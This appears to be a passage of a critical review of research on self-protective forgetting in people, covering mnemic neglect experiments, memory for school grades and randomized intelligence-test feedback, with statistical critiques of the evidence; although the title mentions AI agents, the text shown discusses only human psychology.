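# Self-protective forgetting in people and in AI agents that edit their own memory

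## What is self-protective forgetting, and what would count as evidence for it?

Self-protective forgetting is the tendency to remember information less well, or less accurately, when it implies a fault in something a person considers important about themselves. It is a form of motivated memory, in which remembering and forgetting are biased toward what the person would like to be true. Sigmund Freud described cases of it in 1901, and experimenters were looking for it by the 1940s. Psychologists have disagreed ever since about how much of it there is and whether a motive causes it.

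*Memory as a Self-Protective Mechanism* (Sedikides and Green, 2009) gives the everyday example of a journal editor who approves of one part of a manuscript and disapproves of another. Suppose the editor praised the experiments and called the statistics careless. A month later, the researcher can repeat the compliment almost word for word but cannot say what the complaint was. She may have forgotten the complaint because it hurt, but there are other possible explanations. She may have only skimmed it because she was late for a train. She may have told five friends about the compliment, which helped her remember it. Or she may remember the complaint and prefer not to discuss it.

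### Where a bias could enter

Memory researchers divide remembering into encoding (taking something in and forming a trace of it), storage (keeping the trace) and retrieval (finding it again). A bias could enter at any of these stages. Some selection happens even earlier, when people avoid learning bad news about themselves and so have less of it to forget. *Mnemic Neglect* (Sedikides, Green and colleagues) describes a 1993 experiment in which people chose questions to ask themselves in private to find out whether they had a certain trait. They picked revealing questions to check whether they were friendly, such as whether they would invite a new neighbour to dinner, but uninformative ones to check whether they were unfriendly, such as whether they go to football games.

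If the bad news arrives anyway, how well the person remembers it depends largely on what they do with it in the first few seconds. Sedikides and colleagues propose that people do read and encode a threatening remark, but think about it only briefly and don't connect it to what they already know about themselves. With praise, they do the opposite. The researcher connects the compliment to her other good experiments, her training and what her supervisor used to say, and each connection gives her another way to recall it later. She has fewer ways to recall the complaint because she connected it to little else.

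During storage, retelling and brooding strengthen some memories but not others. At retrieval, the items recalled first can make the rest harder to recall, an effect called output interference. The researcher might also push the complaint out of mind as they start to remember it, which is closer to deliberate forgetting.

Two kinds of test help to tell these stages apart. In free recall, participants write down whatever they can remember on a blank page. In recognition, they see the original items mixed with new ones, called lures, and judge which they saw before. Recognition tests provide the cue that people must find for themselves in free recall. If the researcher cannot recall the complaint but picks it out at once from a list, she stored it but has trouble retrieving it. The trouble may still have begun at encoding, since a remark she barely thought about then will be hard to retrieve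 later. To narrow this down, an experimenter can change people's motives, for half of them before they read the remarks and for the other half after reading but before recall. If only the early change affects recall, the bias enters at encoding.

### Threat, protection and enhancement

Sedikides and colleagues borrow a definition of self-threat in which favourable views of oneself are "questioned, contradicted, impugned, mocked, challenged, or otherwise put in jeopardy". Not every unpleasant event fits this definition. A burglary is unpleasant but implies no fault in the victim. A remark that the researcher talks too much at lunch does imply a fault, though perhaps one she doesn't mind having. Calling her "careless with statistics" is a self-threat because it criticises her for something she cares about.

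Self-protection is the motive to avoid a worse view of oneself, and self-enhancement is the motive to gain a better one. A study that only compares memory for praise with memory for criticism cannot distinguish them, because either motive would make people remember praise better than criticism. With a baseline for comparison, self-protection should lower recall of criticism below the baseline and leave recall of praise near it, while self-enhancement should raise recall of praise above it.

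### Four things that look alike

The researcher's silence about the complaint could have four explanations. She may never have stored it, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. She may remember it but have reinterpreted it, so that she now recalls "careless" as "a note about formatting". Or she may remember it exactly and not report it.

| What happened to the complaint | Free recall | Recognition among lures | What would give it away |
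|---|---|---|---|
| Not stored | Missing | No better than guessing | No cue brings it back |
| Stored, not retrieved | Missing | Correct | A good cue brings it back |
| Remembered, reinterpreted | Present, but altered or softened | Often correct | She knows the wording and misjudges its meaning |
| Remembered, not reported | Missing | Depends on her candour | Privacy or payment brings it back |

The usual scoring can count a distorted memory the same as a missing one, because it discards distortions as errors. In the experiments that Sedikides and colleagues review, participants read statements about how they, or a stranger called Chris, would behave. Some who had read that they would cheat in a relationship later wrote that they would not. Across four experiments combined, participants made an average of 0.33 such reversals for damaging statements about themselves and 0.07 for the same statements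 about Chris.

Withholding is the oldest of the four worries. In *Psychopathology of Everyday Life*, Freud (1901) remarks that when parents gave him their neurotic daughter's medical history, he could hardly tell what they had forgotten from what they were hiding.

The four can also work together. Stanley and De Brigard (2019) argue that several memory mechanisms help people who often do wrong keep believing they are morally good. A flattering self-image is therefore poor evidence for any one mechanism.

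### Explanations that need no motive

Criticism differs from praise in more than how much it hurts. It may be vaguer or wordier, or appear in a duller context. Experimenters usually control for these differences by keeping the statement the same and changing whom it describes. Half the participants read that they would make fun of others' looks, and half read that Chris would. If people recall the statement less well when it is about themselves, the wording cannot explain the gap. Sedikides and colleagues call this effect mnemic neglect. They acknowledge, however, that people may pay special attention to a stranger's vices for their own safety, in which case the gap would come from unusually good memory for Chris. To address this, an experimenter has to vary the threat while keeping the statement and the person it describes the same, for instance by boosting some participants' confidence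 beforehand.

Expectation is a rival explanation that is harder to rule out. Most people expect themselves to behave well, so if people recall information poorly when it doesn't fit their expectations, they will forget criticism whether or not it hurts. It isn't clear that people do recall such information poorly. Sedikides and Green cite two meta-analyses in which, overall, people had better recall of behaviour that clashed with their impression of someone than of behaviour that matched it. They also tested the explanation directly by adding two targets to the usual pair: a close friend, and a version of Chris whom an opening paragraph described as extraordinarily kind and trustworthy. Participants expected better conduct of this Chris than of themselves, so if expectation were the cause, the neglect of misdeeds should have been strongest for this Chris. Instead, it was strongest for the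 self, weaker for the friend, and weakest for the two versions of Chris.

Participants in a companion experiment thought of themselves as relatively unkind or untrustworthy, so an unkind act should not have surprised them. They neglected such acts too. I give this result some weight, but a student who rates her own kindness below average may still expect to be kind most of the time.

Mood is another possible explanation. Criticism lowers it, and a low mood could change what people attend to or recall. People may also favor pleasant memories in general, even when their own faults are not involved. In a study by Mather and Knight that Sedikides and Green discuss, older adults recalled more positive than negative pictures, but the pattern reversed when they had to listen to changing sounds at the same time. The pictures were not about the participants, so people can favor positive memories without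 any self-threat. Researchers can test for the effect of mood by measuring or inducing it separately. In one experiment, they first told participants that they were very creative or very uncreative. Those told they were creative were in a better mood, but mood did not account for the differences in what people recalled.

People may remember good news better because they repeat it more often, without any wish to forget bad news. Schmidt (2006) points to selective rehearsal as an explanation of some laboratory forgetting that doesn't require inhibition of the memory. A surprise test a few minutes after reading, with a filler task in between, leaves little time for rehearsal, so a gap between memory for good and bad news at that point must have another source. If the gap then widens over days, something during storage is adding to it. A gap that shrinks is harder to interpret, because any gap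 gets smaller as people forget both kinds of news and scores approach zero. Rehearsal is an alternative to the idea that people suppress bad memories, but it can still be motivated, since a person may rehearse a compliment because she enjoys it.

The last alternative explanation is guessing. Sedikides and Green cite an estimate that about 50% of the events in people's lives are pleasant and 25% unpleasant. Someone who has forgotten how an event went and guesses "well" will be right twice as often as someone who guesses "badly", and their wrong guesses will all make events seem better than they were. Researchers can check for this by testing people with poor records. If these people guess from their record, their errors should make their results seem worse than they were, whereas self-protective forgetting should still produce errors in their favour.

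Recognition tests offer another check, because lures reveal how readily a person says yes. Take an invented participant who accepts 90% of the real praise and 50% of the fake praise, but 50% of the real criticism and 10% of the fake criticism. On the real items alone, she seems to have forgotten half the criticism and a tenth of the praise. Signal detection theory, the usual way of scoring such tests, measures memory as

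d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of old items she accepts, F is the share of lures she accepts, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For praise, d′ is 1.28 − 0. For criticism it is 0 − (−1.28). Both come to 1.28, so she tells old from new equally well in the two cases and is simply quicker to say yes to a compliment.

Paying people for accuracy mainly affects what they choose to report. If they earn a dollar for each correct item, they lose money by leaving out embarrassing ones. If payment closes the gap in recall, people were withholding items or had not searched their memory very hard. If the gap remains, withholding is a less likely explanation, although a small sum may not be enough to get people to admit a large fault.

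### From Freud's repression to Greenwald's historian

Johann Herbart, a founder of scientific psychology, used the word "repression" in 1824–25 to describe how one idea keeps others out of consciousness, which has limited room. *The unified theory of repression* (Erdelyi, 2006) recounts how Freud later gave this mechanism a defensive purpose, keeping unbearable ideas out of awareness. Many textbooks add that repression must itself be unconscious. Erdelyi traces that requirement to Freud's daughter Anna, who in 1936 reserved "suppression" for the conscious version, and argues that Freud used the two words interchangeably.

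Freud's evidence in 1901 was largely his own lapses. Going through his accounts, he found the name of a patient he could not remember, though he had visited her daily for weeks. She was a fourteen-year-old he had treated for hysteria. She kept complaining of abdominal pains, and two months later she died of a cancer whose first sign he had perhaps overlooked. Freud concluded that every case of forgetting he had examined rested on "a motive of displeasure".

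The story is moving but weak evidence. Freud mostly analysed lapses that astonished him, and he kept no count of the painful things he remembered. He also allowed that people could forget something harmless because it was connected to something painful. He once could not find a shop that sold safes, and explained this by his estrangement from a family who lived in the same building. If such a loose connection is enough, few lapses could count against the theory.

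He also quotes Charles Darwin's "golden rule" of writing down at once any fact that opposed his results, because Darwin forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones. This observation is equally consistent with self-protection and expectation.

Experimenters then tried to produce the effect. Bluma Zeigarnik had found in 1927 that people usually recall interrupted tasks better than completed ones. Saul Rosenzweig in 1943 and A. F. Glixman in 1949 found the reverse when interruption signalled personal failure. David Holmes reviewed the laboratory literature in 1974 and again in 1990, and suggested abandoning the concept of repression because experiments had not confirmed it. Erdelyi replied that none of the experiments Holmes reviewed had tested whether the process was unconscious, even though Holmes himself had made that a criterion for repression. Erdelyi proposed a broader definition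 that covers both inhibiting memories and distorting them.

Kihlstrom (2006), in *Repression*, objected that Erdelyi's definition is so broad that it makes the concept meaningless, and that Erdelyi had given no evidence that repression happens. Najmi and Wegner (2006), in *The united states of repression*, added that trying to suppress a thought often makes it more accessible. This counts against forgetting by active effort, but less against the proposal that people give criticism little thought when they first encounter it.

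In *The Totalitarian Ego*, Greenwald (1980) had already shifted the discussion from buried memories to the self as a biased "personal historian". He groups the biases into three kinds. Egocentricity is remembering events as if one were at their centre. "Beneffectance", a word he coined, is taking credit for success while denying responsibility for failure. Cognitive conservatism is preserving what one already believes, if necessary by misremembering earlier opinions so that they seem not to have changed.

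Greenwald proposes that the biases persist because they keep a large body of knowledge in order, much as a library works better if it doesn't change its catalogue with every improvement in cataloguing. He allows that a wish to feel good may also play a part, and so may the information people receive, since others pass on favourable news more readily. The argument is suggestive, but it infers that the biases are useful from how common they are, and common habits aren't necessarily useful.

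Researchers can also test his account. Most people think well of themselves, so conservatism and self-protection both favour forgetting criticism. But in someone with a low opinion of herself, conservatism would favour remembering criticism that confirms her view, while self-protection would still favour forgetting it.

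## Do people forget criticism of themselves?

Most of the evidence comes from the mnemic neglect design, which Constantine Sedikides and Jeffrey Green introduced in 2000. It compares how well people recall the same behaviours when the list describes them and when it describes another person, called Chris. People usually recall fewer of the bad behaviours when the list is about themselves, and the gap is about one behaviour in eight. How much of the gap comes from a wish to avoid criticism is less certain than Sedikides and Green suggest.

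### The sham personality test

In the first experiment, participants used a computer to answer 45 questions from the "Michigan Omnibus Personality Inventory", which the experimenters falsely presented as a valid and widely used test. The computer then appeared to calculate a score. According to Sedikides and colleagues, half the participants were led to believe that the test could predict specific things they were likely to do. The other half believed they were about to read the results of an earlier test-taker, Chris. Everyone then read the same 32 behaviours at their own pace.

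The behaviours concerned four traits. Students in pilot studies had rated trustworthiness and kindness as important to how they saw themselves, and modesty and not complaining as less important. Each trait had four good behaviours and four bad ones. For example, borrowing people's belongings without their knowledge counted as untrustworthy, and constantly talking about how much there is to do counted as complaining.

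Participants spent two and a half minutes on a geography task. Then, without warning, the experimenters asked them to write down every behaviour they could remember, one to a page, in about five minutes. Two judges decided which answers matched the list, without requiring the exact wording, and agreed 98% of the time.

The table gives the share of each kind of behaviour that participants recalled, first in this experiment and then averaged over the experiments that used the basic design.

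| | Important trait, good | Important trait, bad | Unimportant trait, good | Unimportant trait, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, about oneself | .39 | .31 | .18 | .14 |
| First experiment, about Chris | .36 | .40 | .17 | .15 |
| Average, about oneself | .42 | .30 | .19 | .18 |
| Average, about Chris | .40 | .41 | .20 | .18 |

On average, people recalled 2.4 of the eight important faults when the faults were their own and 3.3 when they were Chris's. They recalled praise of themselves and praise of Chris about equally well. Compared with their memory for Chris, their memory for themselves seems to show self-protection but little self-enhancement.

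The unimportant traits show no gap, which fits the idea that the gap depends on threat, since someone who doesn't mind being called a complainer has little to protect. The first experiment alone is weak support for this, because people recalled so few of these behaviours that a cut of a quarter, roughly the drop for important faults, would only have lowered recall from .15 to about .11. The averages are better evidence, because even a gap that small should be visible across many experiments.

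In their second experiment, Sedikides and Green dropped the sham test and asked participants to imagine that the description came from people who knew them well. The results were the same. Sedikides and colleagues take this as a sign of how powerful the effect is, but it could equally be a reason for doubt, because an imagined insult shouldn't hurt much. Many later experiments used this imagined version.

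### Why the criticism is hard to recall

According to the mechanism described earlier, people think only briefly about criticism and don't connect it to what they know about themselves, but neither should stop them from storing the criticism in memory.

Green, Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Forgotten but not Gone*, tested whether people store the criticism of themselves that they fail to recall. After the usual free recall, participants saw 64 behaviours, half of them new, and classified each as old or new. Accuracy was the average of the proportion of old items called old and the proportion of new items called new, so guessing would give .50. Free recall of important faults showed the usual gap, .30 for oneself and .40 for Chris. Both groups scored .88 on recognition, so people could still recognise criticism that they had failed to recall.

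A score of .88 may mean the test was too easy to reveal a weaker memory. In a dissertation that Sedikides and colleagues summarise, Brett Wells made it harder by waiting 48 hours before testing people. Recognition of important faults fell to .71 for oneself and .76 for Chris, and recognition of praise fell to .69 and .78. People were slightly worse at recognising both criticism and praise when it was about themselves, and the gap was no larger for criticism.

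Green and colleagues did find one hint of defensiveness in recognition. In the first of their two experiments, people were more reluctant to call an important fault "old" (seen before) when it was about themselves, even though they could tell old from new equally well. This is a bias in answering rather than in memory, and it didn't appear in the second experiment.

People do read the criticism of themselves. Wells timed participants, who spent 4.1 seconds on each important fault of their own and 4.0 seconds on each of Chris's. They still recalled 21% of their own important faults and 39% of Chris's.

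If the difference lies in how much people think about what they read, then giving them less time to think should reduce or remove it. Sedikides and Green showed each behaviour for either eight seconds or two. With eight seconds, people recalled 33% of their own important faults and 42% of Chris's. With two, they recalled 32% of both. Recall of praise about themselves fell from 45% to 23%. The extra six seconds improved recall of everything in this comparison except criticism of themselves.

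Wells got a more striking result by making some participants hold a six-digit number in mind while they read each behaviour.

| Important traits | Criticism of oneself | Criticism of Chris | Praise of oneself | Praise of Chris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra task | .29 | .40 | .45 | .39 |
| Holding a number in mind | .26 | .18 | .15 | .23 |

People whose minds were occupied remembered criticism of themselves better than anything else on the list. Sedikides and colleagues suggest that criticism gets quick attention, perhaps because threats often need a fast response. They suggest that people then give it less of the slower thought that makes other material easy to recall. In another experiment, participants rated how good or bad each behaviour was as they read it, which kept their attention on the behaviours but left less room for other thoughts. They recalled 29% of the important faults,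 whether the faults were their own or Chris's.

The evidence for the second part of the mechanism, keeping criticism separate from self-knowledge, is less clear. Pinter, Green and two colleagues asked people to consider either why each behaviour described them or why it didn't. Considering why it didn't led to worse free recall but left recognition unchanged, as the theory predicts. The instruction made much more difference for praise, where recall was .37 when people considered why the behaviour described them and .14 when they considered why it didn't. For criticism, the figures were .21 and .12. One explanation is that people already keep criticism separate from self-knowledge, so telling them to do so changes little.

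Asking people to connect criticism to themselves did not bring their recall of it up to the level of praise, as it should have if distance alone explained the forgetting. Recall was .21 for criticism and .37 for praise, a larger difference than under the opposite instruction. *The Waxing and Waning of Mnemic Neglect* (Zengel, Wells and Skowronski, 2018) says that connecting the criticism to oneself removed the effect in this experiment, but the averages don't support that, at least if the effect is the difference between praise and criticism. Perhaps people find little to connect an accusation to when they think it is false.

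The gap might also arise during recall. Praise that comes to mind early could block recall of criticism, which is called output interference. Sedikides and Green looked for runs of praise in the first half of people's answers and runs of criticism in the second half, and found neither. Leonard Newman and colleagues did find that the order of recall matters in another way. When people wrote all their answers on a single page, where they could reread them, the gap appeared only in the first two and a half minutes.

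A simpler possibility is that people remember their faults but would rather not write them down. An experiment that Sedikides and Green designed for another purpose bears on this. Participants read 64 behaviours, half about themselves and half about another person, Chris. At recall they did not have to say whom each behaviour described, so writing "would lie to parents" admitted nothing about themselves. They still recalled a smaller proportion of their own important faults than of Chris's (.22 against .28). The gap was about half the usual size, so reluctance may account for some of the usual gap, though the longer list could also have shrunk it. Participants also recalled praise better when it was about themselves, which rarely happens in the standard design. Sedikides and colleagues call that an unsettled puzzle.

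### What weakens the effect

If people neglect criticism because it threatens them, they should remember it better when it is less threatening or more useful. Two experiments tested this, again with Chris as the comparison.

In the first experiment, participants read either that traits such as kindness stay fixed for life or that they change constantly. A fault that people can change is less damning and more useful to know about. In the second, an experimenter interrupted to ask for help with a "brief pilot study" of word puzzles. For some participants, most of the puzzles contained words related to improvement, such as "aspirations" and "raises", which were meant to put them in a frame of mind to learn about their faults.

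| Important faults recalled | About oneself | About Chris | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told that traits are fixed | .18 | .32 | .14 |
| Told that traits change | .26 | .32 | .06 |
| Neutral puzzles | .27 | .35 | .08 |
| Puzzles about improvement | .39 | .36 | −.03 |

In both experiments, memory for one's own faults improved while memory for Chris's barely changed. A motive to protect oneself should produce this pattern, and the wording of the behaviours can't easily explain it, because the wording stayed the same.

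However, the differences are small compared with the noise in this kind of experiment. People's recall scores typically have a standard deviation of about .18. With fifty people in each of four groups, the difference between two gaps would have a standard error of about .05. A gap that falls from .14 to .06 has changed by less than two standard errors, and one that falls from .08 to −.03 has changed by about two. Results of this size need to be repeated before they count as strong evidence.

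Zengel and Skowronski repeated the improvement puzzles in an unpublished experiment. Some people did the puzzles before reading the behaviours, and others did them between reading and recall. This comparison is needed to tell whether a bias enters at encoding or at retrieval. The gap was .14 with no puzzles, .04 when the puzzles came before reading, and .14 when they came after. Sedikides and colleagues conclude that the motive acts during reading, not during recall.

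The averages behind those gaps make the conclusion doubtful. People recalled .22 of their own important faults when the puzzles came first and .23 when they came afterwards, so the timing made almost no difference. They recalled .26 of Chris's important faults when the puzzles came first and .37 when they came afterwards. There is no obvious reason why thinking about improvement should make people forget a stranger's misdeeds, and chance variation in the Chris groups would explain the pattern at least as well.

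Who gives the criticism may matter too. In another experiment, each participant came to the laboratory with a close friend or romantic partner. The experimenters paired some participants with their own companion and others with someone else's. The companion supposedly read the participant's test answers and picked out behaviours that described the participant. People recalled 35% of the important faults when they came from a friend or partner, and 29% when they came from a stranger. They recalled less of the praise from a friend or partner (31%) than from a stranger (37%). Sedikides and colleagues suggest that people feel safer with a friend and want to improve for the sake of the relationship. But a friend's criticism is also better informed, so people may think harder about it. The experiment had no Chris condition to help distinguish these explanations.

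Anxious people seem to neglect criticism less. In three studies by Jo Saunders, people low in anxiety recalled important faults poorly, as usual, but people high in anxiety did not. Three further studies gave the same result. In two experiments on social anxiety, Zengel and colleagues found that more anxious people recalled a disproportionate number of their own important faults, while recall of Chris's faults hardly varied with anxiety. This held for both untrustworthy and socially awkward behaviour in the first experiment, but only for socially awkward behaviour in the second.

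The second result suggests that people remember criticism that fits how they already see themselves. The experiment discussed earlier on people who thought themselves relatively unkind or untrustworthy does not fit this well. They recalled .36 of their own important faults and .60 of Chris's. People with a better opinion of themselves recalled .28 and .53, so the gap was almost the same. Perhaps anxious people dwell on awkward behaviour because they fear it and not just because they expect it, but none of these experiments measured what people thought about as they read.

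The evidence on whether people with low mood remember criticism better is mixed. Saunders found in three experiments that people with more symptoms of depression recalled more of their own important faults than people with fewer symptoms, and recalled those faults better than praise. Zengel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their two social anxiety experiments and didn't find it in either.

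Repressors are at the other extreme. Psychologists identify them as people who report little anxiety but score high on a scale of wanting to appear virtuous. Saunders and two colleagues found that repressors were especially likely to forget criticism, particularly of traits they believed to be fixed.

### Does an ego boost remove it?

Sedikides and colleagues also count the creativity experiment mentioned earlier among their best evidence that self-protection causes the effect. Green and colleagues first had people think of uses for a brick and a candle for five minutes, then told them that they ranked in either the 93rd or the 31st percentile for creativity. People who have just had good news about themselves should be less bothered by criticism, and so should remember it better. According to the 2016 review, the effect appeared after the bad news but not after the good news.

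| Important traits | Praise of oneself | Criticism of oneself | Praise of Chris | Criticism of Chris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told they were uncreative | .44 | .30 | .40 | .43 |
| Told they were creative | .30 | .33 | .47 | .46 |

Whether the effect disappears after good news depends on which difference one calls the effect. The difference in recall between praise and criticism of oneself disappears, falling from .14 after the bad news to −.03 after the good news. But Sedikides and colleagues prefer to compare criticism of oneself with the same criticism of Chris, because the behaviours are then identical. That gap is .13 after both the bad news and the good news. The review prints the last figure in the table as .48, which would make the gap after good news slightly larger. Green and colleagues report that the gap after good news was highly significant.

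The ego boost didn't significantly improve recall of criticism, which was .33 after the boost and .30 after bad news. But people who had just heard that they were creative recalled much less praise than those who had received bad news. Green and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that there may be a limit to how far people can inhibit criticism, and that people who have received bad news compensate by dwelling on praise.

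That is a reasonable explanation of the result, but it means the experiment is evidence about self-enhancement. The experiment doesn't show that recall of criticism rises when threat falls. The only finding that suggests this is a correlation. Among people who received good news about their creativity, those who reacted to it more favourably also recalled more criticism (r = .33). The experiment didn't control how favourably people reacted, so some other difference between them could explain the correlation.

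### Does memory for oneself fall, or memory for Chris rise?

One remaining objection is that people may pay special attention to a stranger's vices, rather than forget criticism to protect themselves.

Several results fit this objection well. When displays lasted eight seconds instead of two, people recalled more of Chris's faults but no more of their own. Another experiment used milder misdeeds, such as taking a pen from a bank, which are weaker signs of a bad character. The gap between recall of Chris's faults and recall of one's own was .12 for serious misdeeds and .06 for mild ones. It shrank mainly because people recalled fewer of Chris's faults when they were mild (.36) than when they were serious (.41). Recall of their own faults barely changed, at .30 for mild ones and .29 for serious ones.

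Newman and colleagues found something similar with defensive pessimists, people who expect the worst in order to prepare for it. Defensive pessimists recalled an average of 1.75 of their own important faults and 1.81 of Chris's, while other participants recalled 1.67 of their own and 3.08 of Chris's. The defensive pessimists showed no mnemic neglect, but they remembered their own faults no better than the other participants did.

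On average, people remember Chris's faults and virtues almost equally well (.41 against .40). If they were on their guard against Chris, they should remember the faults better, and in some single experiments they do, by about .04. Praise of oneself is at .42, so only criticism of oneself, at .30, differs much from the rest. In Wells's number task, being free to think helped people remember praise of Chris and praise of themselves as well as criticism of Chris, so the benefit was not limited to Chris's faults. People give extra thought to most of what they read about important traits, but seem not to do so for criticism of themselves.

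The experiments on changeable traits and improvement, and those on social anxiety, also count against the objection, because only memory for oneself changed, not memory for Chris. On balance, people's memory for their own faults probably is reduced. But memory for Chris is still an unreliable baseline, so when an experiment shows only a change in the gap between the two, each needs to be checked separately.

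However, poorer recall needn't come from a motive. In pilot work, people found the bad behaviours implausible as descriptions of themselves. Someone who reads that they would make an obscene gesture at an old lady, and who has never done anything like it, has no memories to connect it to, whereas praise for keeping secrets will remind them of several times they did. People know nothing about Chris, so they have to build an impression of him from the list, and this links the behaviours to one another. Criticism of oneself would then be hard to recall because it is the only kind of item that people can't connect to anything else.

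This account would explain why imagined criticism has as much effect as supposedly real criticism. It explains less well why people who consider themselves untrustworthy show the same gap, since they should have some relevant memories. It also doesn't predict that a belief about whether traits can change would affect recall of the same behaviours. If that result holds up in larger samples, it would be the best reason to prefer a motivational explanation.

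### How large and how reliable is it?

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within groups. Comparing memory for criticism of oneself with memory for criticism of Chris, the averages and standard deviations in Green and colleagues give d = 0.57 in their first experiment and 0.65 among people who had received bad news in their second. The experiment with serious and mild misdeeds gives 0.69 for the serious ones, and the group without puzzles in Zengel and Skowronski's unpublished experiment gives 0.80. These are medium to large effects by the usual conventions, though the difference is about one forgotten behaviour out of eight.

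Most of these figures come from people who helped develop the theory. Zengel and colleagues raised this problem. In December 2017 they searched a database of psychology publications and found only 22 on mnemic neglect, many of them by Sedikides and Green's team. They set out to test the effect independently, but Zengel was by then working at Sedikides's university, and he and Skowronski had written the 2016 review with Sedikides and Green.

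Their first study gave 150 online workers descriptions of either themselves or Chris and tested their recall after either a few minutes or 48 hours. The effect appeared at both delays. According to Sedikides and colleagues, who cite Wells's dissertation, on which the article draws, recall of faults was .25 for oneself and .39 for Chris after the short delay, and .08 and .20 after two days. The absolute gap shrank a little, as it must when people forget nearly everything. But recall of one's own faults fell from about two thirds of recall of Chris's to two fifths, so the disadvantage lasts at least two days.

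The effect doesn't always appear. Newman and colleagues compared Black and White students, expecting Black students to protect themselves more because they often have reason to attribute criticism to prejudice. Black students recalled 15% of their own important faults and 25% of Chris's. White students recalled 31% and 29%, which shows no mnemic neglect. The review presents this as support for the theory, since the group expected to protect itself more had the larger gap. But the White students' result is also a failure to find the basic effect in people who might be expected to show it.

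There are few studies, many of them small, and some results are unpublished, so experiments that found no effect may be missing from the literature. Researchers usually check for this with a meta-analysis, which pools results across studies. Liu, Deng and Yang published one on mnemic neglect in the journal *Memory* in 2025, and Arnould's reference entry, *mnemic neglect effect*, lists a public dataset for it. But pooling cannot correct a weakness that the studies share, and nearly all the studies described here use the same four traits and much the same list of behaviours.

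Studies with other methods give conflicting results. In several of them, people judge whether adjectives describe them and later try to recall the adjectives. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Medial Prefrontal Cortex* tested whether a weak electric current through the front of the brain changes how people process information about themselves. It found strong "mnemic neglect". The difference in recall between good and bad adjectives depended strongly on whether people had said the adjectives described them. The current did not change this pattern.

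*Self-Serving Episodic Memory Biases* reports nearly the opposite. Most people recalled negative words better if they had earlier accepted them as true of themselves. Only repressors lacked this advantage, and the difference between them and other people did not grow over two days. In both studies the participants sorted the words into those that described them and those that didn't, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. Still, the second result may mean that people remember faults they admit to and forget accusations they reject. The sham personality test supplies mainly accusations that people reject.

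The clearest contrary result comes from *Get out of my head*, a brain imaging study in which 34 people received feedback about themselves and about another person. In a surprise memory test, they remembered much more of the feedback about themselves (d = 1.20). The advantage came almost entirely from feedback that clashed with how they saw themselves. Such feedback can be too kind as well as too harsh, so it need not be the criticism that mnemic neglect predicts people will forget. The study also tested memory for associations rather than free recall, and mnemic neglect usually disappears when people have good cues. The result therefore limits how far the effect extends but doesn't contradict the original experiments.

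The choice of traits may be another limit. The two important traits in the standard list, trustworthiness and kindness, mostly concern how a person treats others. The researcher in the opening example could not recall a complaint about carelessness with statistics, which concerns competence. Experiments with the standard list don't show whether people neglect that kind of criticism too.

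## Do people remember their own record as better than it was?

People usually remember their own record as better than it was. When researchers asked people about things they had really done, such as the grades they earned or the money they gave away, and checked the answers, most of the errors made the record look better. The reason for these errors is less clear. People may forget their failures more than their successes, or they may forget both equally and fill the gaps with something flattering. The mnemic neglect experiments cannot show whether people misremember their record, because the criticism in them comes from a sham test or the participant's imagination, which leaves no true record to compare with memory.

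### School grades

Bahrick, Hall and Berger (1996), in *Accuracy and Distortion in Memory for High School Grades*, asked 99 college students to recall their high school grades and checked 3,220 of the answers. The students correctly recalled 89% of their As and 29% of their Ds, and accuracy fell with each step down in grade. Most wrong answers were higher than the actual grade.

Some of this inflation can be explained without a motive. Careless errors would tend to raise low grades, because a D has more grades above it than below. But they should also have lowered many high grades, since an A can only be misremembered as something worse, and people who get into college presumably had more high grades than low ones. Something else must have pushed most of the errors upward.

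Bahrick, Hall and Berger attribute the better memory for good grades partly to students thinking about them more often, and partly to accurate guessing from a consistent record. They attribute the inflation to how students reconstruct grades they have forgotten. In *Fifty Years of Memory of College Grades*, Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa (2008) develop this into a theory in which forgetting and distortion are largely separate. People first forget the particular grade, then fill the gap from their general knowledge of how they did, and most choose something more gratifying than the truth. Bahrick, Hall and Da Costa say their data conflict with theories in which a pleasant false memory actively blocks an unpleasant true one.

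If they are right, people should also invent successes where they have nothing to forget. Chew, Huang and Zhao tested this in a 2020 experiment, described in Amelio and Zimmermann's review *Motivated Memory in Economics* (2023). Several months after an intelligence test, participants saw six puzzles with the correct answers, four from the test and two new. For each puzzle, they could say that they had solved it, had got it wrong, had never seen it or did not remember. Their errors were more often flattering than unflattering, and some people claimed to have solved puzzles they had never seen. Nobody can have repressed a failure on a puzzle that was not in the test, so the errors on new puzzles must come from filling gaps. However, a puzzle looks easier with the answer beside it, which might lead people to assume they had solved it even if they didn't care how clever they were.

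Roy-Chowdhury (2022, also reviewed by Amelio and Zimmermann) followed teenagers over several years and asked them twice a year about their latest mathematics grade. They remembered better grades than they had received, and those with worse grades made more errors. Their memories were more flattering in the autumn survey, about five months after the grades, than in the spring survey, which came sooner. Because this compares the same students at two delays, differences between strong and weak students can't explain the result, but either rehearsal or gap-filling can.

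### Feedback on an intelligence test

Students with poor grades may differ from other students in many ways, including how well they remember things. Zimmermann (2019), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, avoided this problem by randomizing who got bad news.

Students at the University of Bonn solved ten visual puzzles of a kind often used to measure intelligence. Zimmermann placed each student in a group with nine earlier test-takers, picked three of the nine at random, and told the student whether they had ranked above or below each one. Ranking above two or three of them counted as good feedback, and ranking above one or none counted as bad feedback. Because the draw was random, two students with the same rank could get opposite feedback. Students had to repeat the feedback on the next screen, so they could not skip it.

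A month later, 118 of these students answered a surprise question about how many of the three comparisons they had won, and earned 2 euros if they were right. About 91% of those with good feedback were correct, compared with 50% of those with bad feedback. Students who misremembered bad feedback tended to recall winning more comparisons than they had. Twenty minutes after hearing the feedback, all but one of the students had remembered it correctly, so the difference arose later.

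Other students estimated their chance of being in the top half of their group, before the feedback and again either on the same day or a month later. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| | Same day | One month later |
|---|---|---|
| After good feedback | +11 | +11 |
| After bad feedback | −14 | −4 |

Bad feedback lowered the students' opinion of themselves at first, but most of that effect was gone after a month. The effect of good feedback lasted. This fits the memory results well, though those came from different students.

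The 41-point gap could come from optimistic guessing rather than from people forgetting bad news faster, because a score for accuracy counts correct guesses as well as memories. Suppose that four in ten people forget their feedback, whether it was good or bad, and that those who forget all guess they won two comparisons. Everyone who won two will be right, compared with six in ten of those who won one, and this 40-point gap comes entirely from the guesses.

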